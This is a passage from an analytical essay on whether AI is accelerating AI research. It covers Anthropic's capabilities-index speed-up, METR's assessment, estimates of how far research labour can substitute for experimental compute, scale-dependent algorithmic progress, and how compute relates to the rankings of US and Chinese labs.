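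Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this result depends on models the public can't use. Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, as one could from the released models alone. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in September, and a later estimate without the newest models was about 1.7 times.

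These figures supersede Anthropic's earlier position that its pace had not doubled in any sustained way. They also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%.

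METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes around 80% of the present speed-up to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people, and that there were some signs its autonomous work would soon matter more.

The research equation gives a rough estimate of how much extra labour this would take. If software produced half of past progress, as Forethought assumes, and training compute kept growing as before, a doubling of the overall pace means software has been improving about three times as fast. Suppose labour and experiments have equal weight, σ is 1 and experimental compute has grown no faster than before. If AI makes each researcher faster without increasing duplicated work, labour has to become about nine times as productive.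 If AI acts like a larger staff and λ is 0.8, labour has to grow about sixteenfold. With a weight of one third on labour, these figures rise to 27 and about 60.

It is hard to believe that AI had multiplied Anthropic's research labour by nine or more while it was mostly assisting people. Thought may count for more, relative to experiments, than these weights suggest. The company may also have run many more experiments, since METR's firm statement covers only training compute and Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. Or the index may overstate the acceleration. Each of these would reduce the labour that AI must have supplied, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell which of them apply.

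METR gives reasons to doubt the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which AI improves at fastest. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team had some disagreements about the estimate. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

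Outsiders also can't check much of the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. This implies that Anthropic thinks its methods matter and that others could copy them, as we would expect if the software argument is right. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

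Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The mid-2027 date requires only that the rise continue at roughly its recent speed. Near-full automation requires more, because Claude could lead every task and still need a supervisor for each. As long as people still do some tasks, those tasks limit how much automating the rest can speed up research. Anthropic's index also has no work at AL5 from which to extrapolate.

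### Research labour that a laboratory buys with chips

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen a hundredfold in six months, equivalent to doubling about every four weeks. This is the most direct sign that laboratories are using compute to supply research labour. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If it had reached 10% by July, it would have started at 0.1%.

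When an input becomes cheaper for what it does, buyers spend a larger share of their budget on it if it is a substitute for other inputs, and a smaller share if it is a complement. Coding agents did far more per chip in July than in January, and OpenAI gave them a much larger share, which is some evidence that they are substitutes. But the share of any new tool rises when it first becomes useful, whether it is a substitute or a complement. A few more years of figures, after the initial adoption, would be better evidence.

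Spending on agents could also be small while their effect is large. By the cost-share rule, if agents accounted for 10% of research spending, 1% more of them would add about 0.1% to research effort. But that estimate applies only to the last agents a laboratory adds. The first ones, which take over the most tedious and time-consuming tasks, may be worth many times their cost, just as electricity is worth far more to a household than its bill.

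OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. Its statement about inference is more informative than such targets because it concerns how the company uses a scarce resource. It would be more informative if OpenAI also gave a starting share, or the split of its whole research budget between staff, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues list that split among the data companies could publish without revealing much, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. They would also like a controlled trial comparing stronger models with weaker ones, which might avoid the problem that developers are reluctant to work without AI.

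### What hiring and pay reveal

If AI were making researchers less scarce, laboratories should eventually hire fewer of them or pay them less. Neither had clearly happened by late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. But Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research when that period ended, and the totals include the sales and support staff that a fast-growing business needs. Figures for research staff alone in 2026 and 2027 would be a much better test.

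Pay at Anthropic is very high. NDTV Profit's figures for share awards that the company has yet to book imply a cost of about $11 billion a year, or about $2.1 million for each of its 5,300 employees, before salaries. Pay varies widely around that average, for example between a leading researcher and a recruiter. The average also depends on the price of Anthropic's shares, which may reflect the value of its customers and chips as much as that of its people.

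People who expect talent to stay scarce can cite this as evidence. If AI does the routine work and people supply the judgement, each good researcher directs more work and is worth more to the company. According to The Decoder, in one of Anthropic's scenarios people still control the direction of research while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

But pay can also rise sharply when compute limits progress. If σ is 1, a laboratory always spends $75 on compute for every $25 on staff. If its compute bill quadruples in a year and its staff doubles, spending on staff must also quadruple, so pay per person doubles. Adding 1% more staff still raises research effort by only 0.25%, but each person is paid more because they have more chips to work with. Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year on compute per employee, so a researcher who wastes a tenth less of it is worth a large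 salary.

High pay for researchers is also consistent with the software argument. If the first laboratory to automate research gains a long lead, it is worth paying a great deal now for people who can bring automation forward by a month, even if the company won't need them afterwards. Pay would then peak just before automation. A rival may also pay for what a researcher knows. Someone who has seen which methods worked at another laboratory can save a new employer months of experiments, but only until that knowledge spreads.

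Staff's share of research spending is better evidence for choosing between these explanations than the level of pay. The share should rise if people are the limit and chips keep getting more plentiful, and fall towards zero if AI can replace people. Rough figures are about a quarter for MiniMax and Z.ai and perhaps a half for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Much of that difference may come from Anthropic's share price, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic depends more on people than the two Chinese developers do. A trend within one company would be more informative than a comparison between companies.

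Data on pay for different kinds of researcher would also help. If AI replaces people who implement ideas but not those who choose them, the implementers' pay should fall behind. In Tadepalli's model, the value of an additional person peaks when AI can do around 90% of the tasks, so even a long rise in pay for the best researchers wouldn't show that they were irreplaceable. The compute and software arguments both require the best researchers' pay to fall once AI chooses research directions as well as they do.

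## Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Suppose a laboratory fully automated its research and then couldn't get any more chips. Its automated researchers could plan each trial run carefully and code it within minutes, but they would all have to test their ideas on the same hardware. If careful thinking can replace most experiments, progress could continue and perhaps speed up. If it can't, the researchers would soon be waiting for results, and the chips would limit the pace of progress. Which of these happens depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. Published estimates range from about zero to more than 2.5, and both extremes come from the same paper.

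### What laboratories bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how AI companies changed their mix of compute and staff as prices moved. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per employee by about σ times 10%. In logarithms, the relationship is a straight line with slope σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu fit this line to 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, though the years they list for each company add up to 25. They took headcounts from a business database, compute prices from chip rental rates, and wages from company accounts or, where there were none, from job adverts and salary websites. They had no figures for research compute,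 so they divided Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute relative to wages halves, so labour and compute replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then point out that raw compute may be the wrong input. As models grow, laboratories may need larger trial runs to learn anything useful about them. They therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are trial runs close in size to the largest training runs:

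E = x · K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute and K_tra is training compute, so K_res/K_tra is the number of full-size runs that the research compute could supply. The factor x, which is at least 1, allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With E as the input, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more near-frontier experiments.

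An invented example shows why one change reverses the answer. Suppose that over some years wages stay flat, the price of compute falls to a quarter of its starting level, training runs and research compute both grow 100-fold, and staff grow 2.8-fold. Research compute per employee then grows about 36-fold while the price of compute relative to wages falls by a factor of four, which gives a σ of about 2.6.

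The input can instead be measured as the number of near-frontier experiments. Each one now needs a hundred times as much compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs 25 times as much. The company runs the same number as before with 2.8 times as many staff, so experiments per employee have fallen 2.8-fold. Together these changes give a σ of about 0.3. Compute's share of spending rises in both versions, but a rising share suggests substitutes if the input has become cheaper and complements if it has become more expensive.

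Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different cuts of the data.

| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

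Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, so even the raw-compute version depends on how they price chips. The near-frontier version looks more stable, partly because of how they built it.

### The assumption that research takes a third as much compute as training

In this data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year. The near-frontier regression therefore contains no information about how many experiments the laboratories chose to run, and in effect compares headcount with prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed much.

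Later spending estimates contradict the ratio. Epoch AI's count for OpenAI in 2024 gives nine to one, which is 27 times higher, and the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai imply about 3.4 and 7.1 to one. An error that stayed constant over time would do no harm, because the regression gives each company its own constant, but one that grew or shrank over time would matter a great deal.

In the example above, if the number of near-frontier experiments had fallen tenfold over the period, σ would be about 0.9 with raw compute and 1.0 with near-frontier experiments, and the contradiction would disappear. If the number had instead risen 27-fold, from a third to nine, σ would be about 5 with raw compute and −0.7 with near-frontier experiments. The negative estimate would mean the method had broken down, since a company that only minimises costs doesn't respond to a higher price by buying more.

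The published estimates of the split cover only 2024 and 2025, so they can't show the trend. This makes the near-frontier estimate of zero weak evidence that thinking can't replace experiments. The estimate of 2.58 is also weak, because it ignores improvements in algorithms. If algorithms in the example also became ten times as efficient, so that each unit of compute did ten times as much experimental work, the effective price of compute would fall much further and σ would drop from 2.6 to about 1.6. The two versions still raise the useful question of whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

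### How fast research could go on a fixed stock of chips

A σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. If labour and compute start with equal weights, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present level. Tom Davidson uses such ceilings in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* to test whether low values of σ are believable. The table gives the ceilings and the effort a laboratory would reach on the way to them.

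| σ | Effort with 100× the labour | With 900× | With 100,000× | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 316 | none |

The 0.71 figure is close to a 2014 estimate for American manufacturing plants by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Epoch AI's researchers had used it to argue that a software intelligence explosion would stall before algorithms became ten times as efficient. Davidson says economic estimates generally range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100.

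Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research would raise it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is only a guess, but manufacturing data don't measure the effect of better researchers at all.

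He also points out that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, probably because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. As a limiting case, he says that enough AI labour could simulate an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic through thinking alone. This holds for labour in the abstract, but automated researchers run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would take far more compute than running the experiment.

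Davidson's main argument is that the implied ceilings are too low to believe. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and optimise every part of the software. He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. The exact value would matter little at first and a great deal later. In the table, a hundred times the labour gives 6 if σ is 0.83 and 10 if it is 1, but 100,000 times the labour gives 20 and 316.

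This argument relies on intuition about the quantity in dispute, and Davidson says that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. If the recent evidence from Anthropic is right, it rules out the lowest values, because a threefold speed-up of software progress with no extra experimental compute is impossible when the ceiling is 2.

He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that increase would take roughly five years. This estimate is compatible with his later forecast with Houlden.

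### What researchers expected in 2024

Forethought asked five AI researchers about the same scenario as in the later simulation, with 900 times the labour, except that the company's compute kept growing at its usual rate. They thought AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times as fast. If progress rises in proportion to research effort and the inputs have equal weights, those answers correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93.

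That whole range is below 1, which fits the researchers' view that compute would be the main bottleneck. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. But they disagreed about the value of better thinking. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection might find many more of the valuable ones.

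They also distinguished small experiments, which are mostly limited by the time it takes to write the code, from large ones, which are limited by chips. Abundant labour would therefore allow many more small experiments, but their value depends on whether the results hold at larger scales. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so small tests could have led researchers to drop it.

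Some work needs few experiments. One researcher expected large gains from better prompts and better tools around the model. Another suggested organising many copies of a model to produce better work together than any one could alone, then training the next model on that work. Such work still uses inference compute, but it avoids the long wait for large trial runs.

The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents wrote most of a laboratory's code, and the five interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks, so they are not a representative sample. Still, the part of the job they expected to speed up first has sped up, and at Anthropic human code review is now the constraint. Nobody has published whether the laboratories now also run many more small experiments.

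### Whether the formula fits

If raw compute is the input, a constant σ well below 1 is hard to reconcile with how laboratories spend their money. Since 2012, compute for AI research has grown far more than the number of researchers. Suppose that compute per researcher rose ten-thousandfold, that σ was 0.71, and that compute and researchers had equal weights at the start. Then 1% more compute would now add only about 0.02% to research effort, and by the cost-share rule laboratories would spend about 2% of their research budgets on compute, whereas they actually spend something like half to three quarters.

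Low values are easier to defend if near-frontier experiments are the input, because the number of these experiments has changed much less. Davidson thinks the number has fallen worldwide, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. This argument is reasonable for the field as a whole but weaker for any one leading laboratory, because companies such as OpenAI have taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's 2024 research budget could have paid for about nine repeats of that year's final training runs, or 900 experiments at a hundredth of the size.

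Davidson also objects that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. In the research equation, A then multiplies both inputs. Because F has constant returns to scale, A can move outside the function:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(A·K, A·K_inf/c)^λ = θ · A^(φ+λ) · F(K, K_inf/c)^λ

With a fixed stock of chips, F is now a constant. σ affects the size of that constant but no longer determines whether progress accelerates. Acceleration only requires φ + λ to be above 1, which is the same as r being above 1.

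This removes the ceiling, but the available figures still don't imply acceleration, because r must also account for experiments needing less compute over time. OpenAI's compute growth and efficiency gains together raised the number of experiments it could run at a given capability about elevenfold a year. Counting this growth, with the same two-thirds weight on compute, lowers r from about 0.96 to 0.58. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would then slow gradually as ideas got harder to find.

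If only near-frontier experiments are informative, A cancels out. Better algorithms improve the largest runs as much as the trial runs, so they don't let the laboratory run more near-frontier trials. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, progress then accelerates only if φ is above 1. They find a φ above 1 implausible, because even a fixed staff of humans would then produce an explosion. A laboratory could avoid this limit by spending its efficiency gains on more experiments for a while, during which its models would get cheaper but no more capable.

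The formula may also have the wrong form. Davidson calls it a "weakest link" model and suggests a "strongest link" alternative, in which a laboratory has several routes to better AI and needs only one that works without much compute, such as extrapolating from small runs or improving the tools around a model. This is a good reason to expect σ to rise as labour becomes abundant, because laboratories would move towards the routes that use labour best. But the routes that need little compute may soon run out of improvements. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, agents quickly find the improvements within their ability where testing takes little compute.

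The formula also leaves out time constraints. Some discoveries depend on earlier results, so researchers have to run some experiments in sequence. Ho and Whitfill point out that in the standard model, enough researchers could produce unlimited progress almost at once. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of software limits what extra research effort can achieve at any moment. Even with σ above 1, a two-month training run could delay the next step.

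### Algorithms that need large runs to pay off

Anson Ho and others estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given quality fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this improvement one piece at a time. They trained very small models and removed individual innovations, such as newer ways to normalise signals within the network, to measure how much more compute training then took. Together, the innovations they tested reduced compute only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for those they couldn't test, the total was under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

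The missing progress seems to come from innovations that help more in larger runs. The most important is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the team's experiments, the Transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of quality and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. From their fitted curves, the team estimates that the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and that at 2023 compute levels it needed about 1/350 of the LSTM's compute.

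They also include the gain from Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. With the smaller innovations, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of it.

The estimate of 3,360 comes from extending fitted curves nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experimental runs. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and another way of varying the difference gave a far wider range. The finding that gains depend on scale is much more certain than the size of the effect. The finding also covers only how well models predict text after the main training run. Later training methods, which have contributed much of the recent progress, may behave differently.

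If these results hold, a freeze on chips would slow algorithmic progress directly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same line of research to compare algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in training compute. With that growth, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to Transformers.

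At a 13-month doubling time, the estimate of r from OpenAI's inputs would fall from 0.96 to about 0.56. With compute fixed and only labour growing, it would be about 0.19, well below the threshold of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cautions more generally that every existing estimate of r comes from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Some of what researchers counted as better software may have been the effect of more chips.

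Finding such algorithms may also require large runs. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This finding supports the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model.

The Transformer is only partly an example, though. Its advantage was about sixfold at 10^15 operations, while most of the other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gained less than twofold, so it would have stood out even in very small runs. Using eight older chips for three days, the team also found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. This kind of extrapolation would let thinking replace experiments, and it would raise the factor x in Whitfill and Wu's equation. But the extrapolated range of 485 to 35,860 is too wide for a laboratory to judge whether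 an idea is worth a billion-dollar run, so someone would still have to test it at full size.

Readers of the paper have drawn opposite conclusions from it. In the LessWrong discussion *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one reader argued that a software-only explosion was unlikely or would be slow. Another replied that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, nobody could know what a third would do. In a more careful version of the second argument, Forethought says that each level of compute may make new algorithms feasible, and that laboratories have had little time to explore the most recent level. If compute stopped growing now, automated researchers could still search for algorithms that work at today's scale, and past progress would be a poor guide to how many exist.

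Laboratories may also have favoured such algorithms only because they expected more chips, as the software argument claims. The main evidence against this comes from the many researchers who never had much compute. Academics had good reason to look for methods that worked on a few chips, but after 11 years the total gain at small scale was still under 100-fold.

On the other hand, contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun made a small model train 32 times as fast. Part of the speedup came from faster code, and their target was narrow, but the result suggests that researchers had missed a good deal of improvement at small scale because few of them were looking. I think this argument has some merit, but nobody has shown that such gains continue for long.

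A different measure gives a much higher rate. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracks the training compute needed to reach a given score on a broad index of capabilities. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that this amount halves every two months. The measure includes better data and later training methods, which the Gundlach team's experiments leave out. But the models that reach a given score with record low compute come after stronger models, so their developers can copy methods and sometimes learn from the stronger models' outputs. A leading developer with no new chips would have nobody to copy, so this rate probably overstates what software alone could achieve at the frontier.

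### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each discovers. Companies buy more compute for many reasons besides its price, which weakens Whitfill and Wu's estimates, and random allocation would solve this problem. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, laboratories need fewer near-frontier experiments and compute is less of a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill admit that only a few companies could run a test at the frontier, because it needs enough compute for a frontier run.

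A trial could also vary labour by giving some teams ten times as many AI agents as others, with the same compute for experiments. With equal weights on labour and compute, this would easily distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2, but it would do little to distinguish the values that Davidson considers likely. Effort would rise 2.8-fold at σ = 0.83 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1, even though it has a ceiling of 32 at σ = 0.83 and no ceiling at σ = 1. Research results vary so much from team to team that a trial of any practical size would probably miss the difference.

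With 900 times the labour, the two values imply a tenfold and a thirtyfold rise in effort, which would be much easier to tell apart. No company could run this trial with human staff, but Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents would be enough to give 900 each to about thirty teams. The agents could also attempt the same problem repeatedly under different compute budgets, which would average out some of the luck. The trial would measure what today's agents can do with a fixed number of experiments, so Anthropic would have to repeat it as the agents improved.

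## Whether the laboratories with most compute lead today

The leading laboratories all have a great deal of compute, but their ranking doesn't closely follow the number of chips they have. Several Chinese developers with a small fraction of their hardware are less than a year behind.

### Chips and scores side by side

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers use, expressed as the number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, that could perform as many operations. The table lists its estimates for December 2025 alongside each developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month and in mid-August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into months. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models.

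| Developer | Compute, end of 2025, in millions of H100s (90% interval) | Best score, end of 2025 | Best score, mid-August 2026 | Months behind the leader, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | 155.1 | 161.7 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | 153.1 | 157.1 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | 150.0 | 162.5 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | 133.0 | 155.2 | 6 |
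| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 146.9 | 156.2 | 5 |
| Moonshot (China) | no estimate | 146.1 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba (China) | no estimate | 144.8 | 156.4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek (China) | no estimate | 146.5 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai (China) | no estimate | 143.9 | 152.0 | 9 |

Each score is uncertain by two or three points, or about two months, so the August figures can't separate Google from Moonshot or Alibaba.

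At the end of 2025, the three developers with the most compute had the three highest scores, in the same order. Developers with the most compute also appear to have led over a longer period. Since March 2023, 23 models have set a record on the index, counting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google five and Anthropic four. Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers made none. In November 2026, after Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index, the two highest-scoring models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

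The order within the top group is less stable. OpenAI led at the end of 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more compute on each answer than the ordinary version. The ordinary version scored 153.3, almost the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By August Anthropic had moved from third to first. The table probably understates what Google could do, because Google's August score comes from its smaller Flash line and its newest Pro model on the list dates from February.

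Ratings from Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, give a different order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495 and Google with 1,494. OpenAI, the company with the most compute, was fourth with 1,481, ahead of Alibaba with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424. On Arena's chess-style scale, these ratings mean that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. Voters favor pleasant answers as well as capable ones, so the small gaps at the top are weak evidence about research ability.

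### How much of the gap chips explain

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If every developer had equally good algorithms and divided its chips in the same way, OpenAI, with 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, would have led it by about 7 points. The actual gap was 8. Anthropic would have been 2.5 points behind OpenAI and was 5 behind, though eight months later it was slightly ahead. Meta would have been less than 4 points behind and was 22 behind.

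Differences in compute among these five companies should therefore account for a gap of at most about six months of progress. That matters, but a good or bad year of research can easily outweigh it.

Meta had the worst year. Its best model at the end of 2025 was still Llama 4 Maverick, released in April. A year after that release, and after a large hiring spree, Meta's Muse Spark scored 19.5 points more, at a time when the frontier was gaining 14 points a year. This isn't strong evidence that Meta's chips made such a fast recovery possible once it had the right people, because Moonshot, which must have far fewer chips, gained almost 17 points between July 2025 and July 2026.

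SpaceXAI's score in the middle of the table is about what one would expect from its compute. It owns Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, but at the end of 2025 it had the smallest total compute of the five American developers. Its training runs are a better example of compute producing disappointing results. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Grok 3 scored 139.1 in April 2025, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 had scored in January. SpaceXAI has also begun renting out some of its data centres to customers including Anthropic and Google.

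Chip ownership is an even weaker guide to which laboratory leads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google DeepMind used less than a third of Google's share. Google rents much of the rest to other companies, including Anthropic, or uses it for its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

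Even where compute and scores rise together, higher scores could be the cause, because good models attract the money that buys chips. Anthropic's history suggests that this happens. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on the index from June to September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s at the end of 2024, against about 384,000 for OpenAI. Anthropic's compute then grew almost sixfold in 2025. Meta is a cleaner test of the effect of chips alone, because it could pay for them from its advertising business before it had a leading model. It had the fourth-largest amount of compute and the lowest score in the table.

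### Compute spent on research

Anthropic had only two thirds of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 but perhaps nine tenths as much for making new models, which makes its rise to first place less surprising. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute on research and training. That share of its end-of-year fleet is equivalent to about 870,000 H100s. Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that share, its end-of-2025 fleet would have supplied the equivalent of about 790,000 H100s.

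This estimate could be well off. The figure for Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 suggests a bigger gap, with Anthropic spending $6.8 billion and OpenAI $16.3 billion. Epoch offers several explanations for the mismatch, including cheaper chips and growth that came late in the year. If spending is the better guide, Anthropic's research compute was a little over half of OpenAI's.

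The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending has been closing. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, while OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. If the share each company spends on research hasn't changed, the two companies, which have the two best models, now spend about equally on research compute.

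Research spending also gives the best comparison with China, because MiniMax and Z.ai have published accounts. At the rates Epoch AI reports for 2025, Z.ai was spending about $370 million a year on research compute and MiniMax about $190 million. OpenAI's spending on research compute, half of $16.3 billion, was 22 times Z.ai's and 43 times MiniMax's. If training compute differed by as much, the 4.5-point rule implies that Z.ai should have been about 20 points behind OpenAI, or roughly 17 months, and MiniMax about 24 points, or roughly 21 months.

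In February 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax both released models about 10 points, or eight to nine months, behind the best one. Something other than chips contributed about as much as a fivefold increase in compute would have for Z.ai and a tenfold increase for MiniMax. These multiples are rough because the score for MiniMax's model is unusually uncertain.

### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Compute figures for the other Chinese developers are much less certain. Dylan Patel estimates that each leading laboratory except ByteDance's has 100 to 200 megawatts, which would be equivalent to roughly 95,000 to 190,000 H100s if Chinese chips were as efficient as OpenAI's. DeepSeek has far less if leaked minutes of an investor meeting are right. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports from the minutes that the company has the equivalent of about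 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which arrived in the previous two months. These figures put the compute of these laboratories at between a ninetieth and a ninth of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all of China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, only about 1.6 times what OpenAI alone was using.

The lag on the index depends heavily on the release. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, about a month after OpenAI's o1, and scored three points lower. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.2, about what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored more than eight months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, with a score that OpenAI had passed in March.

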